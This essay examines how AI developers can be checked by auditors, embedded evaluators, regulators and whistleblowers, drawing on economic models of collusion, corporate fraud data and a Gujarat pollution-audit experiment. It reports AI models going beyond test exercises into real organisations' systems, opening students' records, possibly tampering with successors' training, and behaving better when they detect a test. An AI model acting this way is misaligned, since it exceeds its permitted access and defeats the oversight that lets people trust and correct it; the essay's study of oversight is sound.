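In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) asked what happens when the watcher and the watched can make a private deal. He imagined a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who checks a sample and reports to the owner. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. If she can also see every payment that changes hands, she can get honest reports cheaply. She pays the engineer a flat wage, so he gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker less when the engineer finds faults.

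This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. A bad report costs the worker money, so both do better if the engineer reports no faults and they share what the worker saves. In this example the engineer becomes useless, and the owner would do better not to hire one.

Tirole expected most of the payments to be in forms other than cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and gave senior managers little reliable information. For an AI evaluator, the payment might be early access to the next model or the prospect of a job.

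If the owner eventually sees some result that depends on quality, such as the number of customers who return the product, she can protect herself by tying the engineer's pay to it. In the extreme case, he bears the whole cost of the faults he overlooks and has no reason to overlook any. An insurer is in a position similar to that engineer's, at least for the losses its policy covers.

Tirole also argued that long relationships help people collude, and that this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. That is an objection to giving an auditor a fixed six-year appointment, since the auditor and the developer would have time to learn to do each other favours.

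Adding watchers makes silence more expensive, which can deter a developer from hiding a fault even if every watcher can be bribed. Suppose that hiding it is worth 100 to the developer, and that each watcher who knows about the fault wants 30 to keep quiet. Bribing three watchers costs 90 and leaves a profit of 10. Bribing four costs 120, so the developer will not try.

The developer has to pay only the watchers who have found the fault, though. If each of four watchers has an independent 40% chance of finding it, the chance that all four do is 0.4⁴, or under 3%, so the developer will usually have at most three to pay. It takes nine watchers to have a better than even chance that four or more will find it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying watchers to hide what they have found from paying them in advance to stop looking.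 To pay in advance, a developer would have to pay every watcher, but people probably charge less to stop looking than to lie. An evaluator who accepts a narrow assignment for a generous fee may not think of it as a bribe.

The amount of money needed to buy a watcher's silence usually matters more than the number of watchers. If hiding a fault in a leading AI model were worth $1 billion to its developer, and each evaluator would keep quiet for a $1 million contract, it would take more than a thousand evaluators to make buying their silence unprofitable. Rewarding evaluators who report faults, or making them liable if they do not, would raise the price of their silence and is more practical than adding that many evaluators.

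Some reforms accidentally make watchers cheaper to bribe. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, point out that checks which stop politicians from enriching themselves have this effect, because an extra dollar means more to someone with less money. They use this to explain why between 61% and 72% of voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. Where a rich elite could easily buy politicians, poor voters preferred a president who enriched himself over one the elite could bribe. An AI evaluator that gave up all its consulting work to be independent might similarly become more reluctant to offend its one remaining client.

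### Waiting for somebody else to speak

Honest watchers can fail too, if each expects another to act. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people gains v if at least one of them speaks up, and anyone who speaks up loses c, which is smaller than v. Each would rather speak up than have everyone stay silent, but would prefer that someone else did it.

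Suppose the watchers cannot coordinate, and each stays silent with the same probability q. Someone who speaks gets v − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets v unless all N − 1 others are silent too, so they get v × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹) on average. People will be willing to do either only if these amounts are equal, which means that qᴺ⁻¹ = c/v. The chance that nobody speaks is qᴺ, or (c/v) raised to the power N/(N − 1).

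If reporting a fault harms a witness half as much as it benefits her, she always reports it when she knows she is the only witness. With two witnesses, the chance that both stay silent is 25%. With ten, the chance that all stay silent is about 46%, and it approaches 50% as more are added. Adding watchers raises the chance that someone notices a fault but lowers the chance that any particular person reports it.

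Giving one named person the duty to report solves the problem, because she can no longer assume that someone else will do it. Reducing the burden of speaking up also helps a lot. If it falls from half the benefit to a tenth, the chance that all ten stay silent falls from 46% to about 8%. The dilemma hardly arises for a journalist, who wants to be the one with the story.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows a similar effect when disclosing evidence costs money. Each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more, and the person they want to inform can end up worse off with additional sources. A party who thinks that person is mistaken expects anyone's evidence to move her closer to its view, on average, so it sees less point in paying to produce its own. If hiding or faking evidence costs money instead,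 one party's openness can encourage others to be open. Confidentiality agreements at AI companies wrongly put the cost on disclosure rather than on concealment.

### When both must agree

Some parties can block decisions as well as report on them. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, found that dividing power between an executive and a legislature protects voters when the two bodies' interests conflict and no policy can go ahead unless both agree. Each body then has a reason to block the other's excesses and the power to do so. The conflict also reveals information that voters would not otherwise get.

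Dividing power without requiring the holders to agree can be worse than leaving it all with one of them. A companion paper from the same year calls this a common pool problem. Suppose a single official can take up to 100 a year from the treasury and values next year's takings at 80% of this year's. If he takes everything, he gets 100 and the voters remove him. If he takes 20 a year for as long as he stays in office, the total is worth 20 + 16 + 12.8 and so on, which also comes to 100. So voters can hold him to 20 a year by re-electing him as long as he takes no more.

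If two officials draw on the same treasury independently and split the 20, each gets 10 a year, worth 50 in total. Either would do much better by taking the other 90 at once. To keep both in line, voters have to accept losing about 33 a year. The remedy is to let one body set the size of the budget and the other decide how to spend it. The body that sets the total then has little reason to inflate it, because the other would get the extra money. This can still fail if the two collude, and Persson and colleagues add that in parliamentary systems the rules for appointing the executive have to guard against collusion.

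Rival AI developers closely resemble the two officials who share one treasury. Each can release a model without the others' consent, and each release uses up part of the same limited safety margin. A developer that holds back leaves more of that margin for its competitors to use. Splitting the industry among more companies would not fix this, and might make it worse.

Large training runs need both a developer and the company that rents it computing power, so something like joint consent is required. But their interests barely conflict, because the supplier earns more when the developer trains more. Persson and colleagues' argument depends on both conflicting interests and joint consent, and it is hard to find a pair of private parties in AI that has both.

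### Who exposes company fraud

These models make assumptions that could easily be wrong, so it helps to check them against what real watchers have done. Company fraud is a good case to study because large companies have many watchers and the frauds that come to light are well documented.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. After removing suits that looked frivolous, they had 216 cases of alleged fraud ("alleged" because the companies almost always settled). They read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had brought the alleged fraud to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

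The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Others exposed the remaining 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for aviation or medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator | 7% |
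| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Banks | none |

No single kind of watcher dominates. Auditors and the SEC, which have a formal duty to look, together exposed fewer than one fraud in five. Employees and industry regulators did better, partly because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work. The media's share rises to almost a quarter when cases are weighted by the size of the fines and settlements, presumably because small frauds are less newsworthy.

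Auditors' experience fits Tirole's model well. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14 or 15% of those whose client's fraud came out another way and 5% of auditors in general. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more business elsewhere to make up for the loss. A client that can choose its auditor does not need secret payments to influence it, because it can take its fees elsewhere.

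In 2002 the Sarbanes–Oxley Act took the hiring and firing of auditors away from managers and gave it to committees of independent directors. Auditors' share of the cases exposed by someone other than the company's leaders rose from 6% before the reforms of that period to 24% afterwards. Several other rules changed at the same time, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen had frightened the profession, so the new committees may not explain all of the increase. But an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them report more problems.

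Employees usually had the best information and often suffered badly for using it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs. Many said they would not do it again.

Cash rewards made a large difference to how often employees exposed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so this reward is often available in that industry. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

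That gap might have other explanations. People in health care might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or their companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more staff can see what executives do. Dyck and colleagues tested both explanations, using data on regulated industries and company hierarchies, and the gap remained. The rewards also did not bring a flood of frivolous suits, which were less common in health care than elsewhere. Protecting whistleblowers' jobs, by contrast, did not visibly help. Employees' share of exposures fell from 18% to 13% after Sarbanes–Oxley introduced new protections, a result that is relevant to drafting whistleblower laws for AI.

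The evidence so far covers only frauds that somebody caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how many go undetected. When Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them should indicate how much was going undetected elsewhere. The paper concludes that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that roughly one large US company in ten is committing fraud in any given year. The new auditors probably missed some frauds too, so the true detection rate may be lower.

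Catching one third of frauds is a poor result for so many watchers. Ten independent watchers would together catch that share if each caught only 4%. Either most of the watchers are very weak, or they are stronger but miss the same frauds. The data can't show which, because they record only who caught each fraud first.

### From fraud to AI

The parts of this evidence about people's motives probably apply to AI too. AI evaluators worry about losing clients just as accountants do, and an employee who reports her employer risks her career in either industry. There is no obvious reason why a large reward would tempt a nurse but not a machine-learning researcher.

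The evidence about detecting fraud applies less well to AI. Few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so the problem is getting them to reveal what they know. But an AI model can have a dangerous ability or tendency that nobody has noticed, including the people who trained it, and rewarding employees for coming forward will not uncover it.

Exposing a fraud can also generate the money to reward whoever exposes it. Share prices fell by about 20% around the day the news broke, and short sellers could profit from the drop. Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act receive a share of what the government recovers. But a near miss at an AI developer may cause no financial loss, and a flaw that mainly threatens people with no ties to the developer may barely move its share price. A legislature could pay whistleblowers a share of fines for breaking safety rules, but it would first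 have to write the rules and set the fines.

Speed also matters. One of the reward cases took five years to resolve and another took ten. Such delays are tolerable when shareholders are harmed, because they can get some of their money back, but an AI developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

Finally, the people who exposed these frauds could take what they knew to courts and regulators, who could stop the frauds because fraud was already illegal. But it may be legal for an AI developer to release a dangerous model, even if someone exposes the plan beforehand.

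## Auditors and outside evaluators

Auditors are the obvious candidates for a private check on AI developers because their job is to check companies. In the strict sense, an auditor compares a company's systems or claims with stated criteria, as an accountant compares its books with accounting rules. An evaluator investigates what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave, often without an agreed standard. People use the words loosely, and METR, a nonprofit that does some of the best-known outside evaluations, once had to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Developers and the US government now want outsiders to do both.

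### How an audit works

A listed company's directors choose its auditors, and the company pays them. AI developers usually choose their own evaluators too, but they don't always pay them a fee. METR is funded by donations, though developers give it free access to their models. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. A developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can't cut off its income, but it can stop giving METR access to its models.

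The auditor and the developer then agree on what the auditor may see. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Even with good access, testing a finished model from outside is getting harder. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

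Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also come too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

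An auditor also needs criteria. Accountants have detailed standards for deciding whether a sale counts as this year's revenue, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable for deciding whether a model might escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods of measuring this risk, and that developers' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

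Evaluators often judge the developer's own argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its conclusions about misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) with eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its analysis of the threats is sufficient. A reviewer can say whether the evidence supports these claims, but there is no external threshold that the company must meet.

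Someone also has to decide who can read an auditor's report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR deserves credit for disclosing this at the top, but readers still couldn't tell how the summary would have differed if it hadn't needed OpenAI's approval.

Auditing accounts and auditing AI differ most in what happens after a bad finding. If an accountant refuses to approve a listed company's accounts, the company can't file its legally required annual report. Its lenders may demand their money back, and the stock exchange may eventually remove its shares. The accountant can't impose these consequences, but the refusal triggers them. An AI developer in the United States doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model, so a bad report has no effect unless somebody else chooses to act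 on it.

### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor hired by the company usually has the most access, because the company decides what auditors can see. The company also decides the scope of the audit and whether to renew the contract.

A public body has less reason to please the company. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to the summary in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 test runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. But a public body won't necessarily run its tests well. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then its standard practice.

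Public evaluators can also depend on the consent of the companies they examine. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, sees leading models before release through voluntary agreements, according to a client note from the accounting firm EY. Such evaluators are also open to political pressure. A draft presidential order of May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the industry objected, and that the order President Trump signed in June allowed 30 days.

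Academics, journalists and security researchers can also audit any product they can buy, without needing permission. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, with a grant from a clean-transport research group, drove diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads and measured their emissions. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the same model had passed its laboratory test. Volkswagen had written software that detected the official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Evaluators fear that an AI model might similarly behave well only when it detects a test.

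The engineers' results came out in 2014, and Volkswagen made excuses for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The engineers did not need permission to find the problem, but they could not keep a car off the market, and they could test only cars already on sale. Self-appointed auditors of AI likewise cannot block a model's release, and they can test it only after the developer has decided to release it.

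### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Early in 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client despite the risk. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an expert in Andersen's standards group, had been objecting to how Enron accounted for its dealings with partnerships it kept off its books. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account.

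That November, Enron admitted it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had shredded documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients and almost all of its 85,000 staff had left.

Andersen did not need Enron's fees, which made up roughly half of one per cent of its worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But the partners who ran the Enron account depended on Enron for their standing and pay, and they made the decisions. An AI evaluator with many clients could have the same problem if the staff it sends to a developer know that their careers depend on being invited back.

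An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays can lose money by honestly reporting bad results. Suppose it expects to make $500,000 a year from the developer for another five years, or $2.5 million in total. In the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, exposing a client raised an auditor's chance of losing it from about 15% to 50%. If the same odds apply here, the evaluator's expected loss from an honest bad report is 35% of $2.5 million, or $875,000. If someone re-checks one in five reports and catches every false one among them, the penalty for lying has to exceed about $4.4 million to outweigh that loss. If the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator, the loss disappears and a small penalty is enough.

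### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to showing what pollution auditors would have reported if someone other than the firms they audited had been paying them, which a scandal like Enron's can't show. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

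Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and sent a report to the state's Pollution Control Board, which could fine a factory or close it. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Competition had driven the price so low that many audits cost less than proper measurements would have.

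The economists took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system, in which auditors were randomly assigned instead of chosen by the factory. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover honest work and leave a modest profit. Independent technicians later re-measured about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures matched the technicians'. The other 240 factories kept hiring auditors as before.

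The technicians also re-measured pollution at some of those 240 factories so the economists could check the auditors' reports under each system. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had made them up.

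Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully under the new rules but kept giving false readings elsewhere, so bad character or poor equipment is unlikely to explain the false readings.

Pollution also fell at the factories under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. This is a moderate fall compared with how much pollution varies between factories. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which the board was most likely to punish. In a related experiment in the same state, the economists had the board inspect some factories about twice as often, and average pollution hardly changed. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for its own audits.

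Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. For example, if auditors had been randomly assigned but not re-checked, they might have been independent but put little effort into their audits.

Most of the Gujarat reforms would transfer to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, someone else could assign the evaluators, and a second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories and plenty of competent auditors, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a leading AI model. Randomly assigning one of four evaluators would do little to keep them from growing familiar with the developer. A technician can also re-measure soot in an afternoon with a standard instrument, whereas two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. And the factories cleaned up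 because the auditors reported to a board that could shut them down, without which accurate readings might have changed nothing.

### Employee-like access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, a new arrangement in which outsiders work inside the developer with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down together, and he thought their promises to do so would be believable only if outsiders could verify them. He was partly motivated by OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which he urged every developer to treat as if it had happened to them. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

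On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him calling the access "employee level".

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team's six members could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic gave them desks, company computers and access to internal tools, but it kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

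Anthropic also published its criteria for evaluators. It wants them to have expertise in testing advanced models and not to own its shares or depend on it for money. METR meets these criteria fairly easily. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also named as an evaluator, meets them less clearly, because the two companies had formed a joint business group in late 2025 to sell services built on Claude.

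OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company set out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. The assignments vary a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors.
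- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This is closer to consulting than to auditing.

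Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and worthwhile investigations, but that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. An employee can wander, ask around and follow a hunch into another team's records, but the assessors get the materials that OpenAI thinks each assignment needs. NPR also found the programme much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's promise.

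The publication terms are better than they first appear. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a serious restriction, because employees' private doubts are among the main things an embedded evaluator could learn that an outside tester could not. But Apollo can announce that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers can then treat the refusal as a bad sign, as the hospital in the previous section's example treated a developer's silence about its test results. They can infer less from a refusal if OpenAI refuses often, for harmless reasons as well as bad ones.

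Even the prospect of outside review can lead a developer to find problems it had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company at first found only three of the four cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems, because its search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files to share with METR, and quite possibly nobody would have found the fourth case otherwise. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

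### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of Anthropic's August risk report. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and was done under terms that predated the embedded team. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

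METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But METR believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

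The agreement in METR's headline is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance will no longer hold as Anthropic improves them, which is its business.

Two more reviews, based on much greater access, followed on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July had been low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks after that date, and a developer can do a lot of training in that time.

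In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and did so, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

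So METR could show all of its reasoning when it had seen little evidence, but much less of it when it had seen a lot. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make AI less safe. But the redactions weaken one of the main arguments for outside evaluation. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can form their own views and everyone can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. With most of the best evidence missing, readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. A second opinion would be especially useful here because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

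### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under this standard.

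The complaint about social ties is fair, but METR's record is some evidence against capture. An evaluator that wanted above all to please Anthropic would not have called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate, or suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. Friendship might still affect which questions METR asks, and outsiders could not easily detect that. Staffing is a more practical worry, because six people are examining a company of thousands.

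Gyges's point about authority is the only one METR can't answer by behaving well. METR needs an invitation to enter, whereas a bank supervisor has a legal right to enter and can order the bank to change what it does. Throwing METR out would probably cause Anthropic some embarrassment, which may well deter it for as long as the public is paying attention. But Amodei's comparison with banking is still much more accurate about where the evaluators work than about what they can do.

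### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and any tendency of the models to break into other systems.
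2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

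Stan lists the deadlines that the White House published in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

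Awkwardly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to apply, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer had met a very low standard.

Desai (2026), a professional auditor, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow assignment, and publish a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods, and independent review of auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from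 being undercut by careless ones.

Both authors sell audits. Desai's firm offers the accredited AI assurance that her article discusses, and stricter rules would presumably bring it business. She is still right about the gap, and her self-interest shows more in what she leaves out. All of her remedies would let the developer keep choosing and paying its auditor, which is the arrangement the economists in Gujarat changed first.

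Some developers have begun to fill the gap with rules for their own auditors, which they can rewrite. OpenAI requires its assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, and Anthropic has published its criteria.

Cotra's argument suggests a better reply, which is that detailed auditing standards would be premature. If nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, an accredited firm with a checklist might certify the wrong things. Rules strict enough to satisfy an accountant might also exclude METR and leave the work to firms that keep good records but know little about how a model could deceive them. This is a good reason not to standardize testing methods yet, but it doesn't justify delaying rules on conflicts of interest, such as bans on auditing controls one designed or holding shares in the company, because those rules don't depend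 on advances in alignment science.

### Whether any auditor can stop a release

A working check has to detect a problem, challenge the decision, stop it, and if necessary reverse it. The arrangements now in use compare like this:

| Arrangement | Detect | Challenge | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that the developer hires | Whatever falls within its assignment | Reports to managers and, under the accord, to a board committee | No | No |
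| Embedded evaluators | Training records, internal use and staff, within agreed limits | Publish conclusions, and disclose important redactions | No | No |
| UK and US government institutes | Models before release, where the developer agrees | Publish, or warn other parts of government | Not by themselves | No |
| Experts whom the European Commission appoints | Models and records that the Commission can demand by law | Report to the Commission, which the developer must answer | The Commission can restrict sale in the EU | The Commission can order a withdrawal from the EU market |
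| Self-appointed testers | Released products | Publicity | No | No |

No private auditor in the table can stop a release, which fits what Rosenbacke and colleagues found when they looked for outsiders with that power in October 2026. Most can also do little to challenge a release, because the developer doesn't have to answer them before it acts. METR's reviews came out months after the dates they covered. Embedded evaluators could do better because they can raise concerns during training, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not promised to wait for the evaluators' answer.

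The European Union's AI Act comes closest to backing an auditor's findings with the power to stop a developer. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can then require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The experts only report their findings, like the auditors in Gujarat. The Commission can't retrieve a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and its orders cover only the European market.

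Under the American accord, the board committee is the only recipient of the auditor's report with the authority to overrule a chief executive. An auditor who persuaded the committee could in effect stop a release. But the companies have not said that the committee must approve a release, and its deadline is the least firm of all, an aim to hold one meeting by the end of January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law go further and include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A legal right of entry for evaluators would answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can make METR leave. To give evaluators the leverage that accountants have, the law would also have to make a release depend on the evaluators' report, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluators.

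## Workers who refuse, resign or report

A developer's own staff see problems as they happen, while outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes a university's AI system that was used to answer questions about its calendar but had begun opening students' personal records. The university's engineers discovered this in the access logs, fixed it and kept no record. Outsiders learned of it only because the university chose to hire August as an auditor.

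Good AI researchers are also very expensive to replace. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old about $250 million over four years. A company that pays so much to hire a researcher loses a lot when one leaves, especially for a rival.

Workers can object inside the company, report to outsiders, resign, or join colleagues in refusing to work. Each generally puts more pressure on the company than the one before, and most also require a greater sacrifice from the worker.

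### Objecting inside the company

An internal objection takes up some of the company's time and perhaps delays a test. The worker usually loses only goodwill, though that can matter at the next promotion.

Executives can also easily overrule an employee's internal warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty House Democrats. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In October, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the episode with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. So the two employees were probably right that closer monitoring would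 have helped, but they had no power to require it.

Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the whole factory by pulling an "andon cord", and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object to decisions at AI developers. If one worker could halt a training run, very expensive chips would sit idle, so the developer would need to limit how long the halt could last. Even a few hours would give someone senior time to look at the evidence.

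Without such protection, people who object can lose their influence while keeping their jobs. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at technology companies in which executives support a safety team, lose interest and gradually cut its funding. When the team's members speak out, the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

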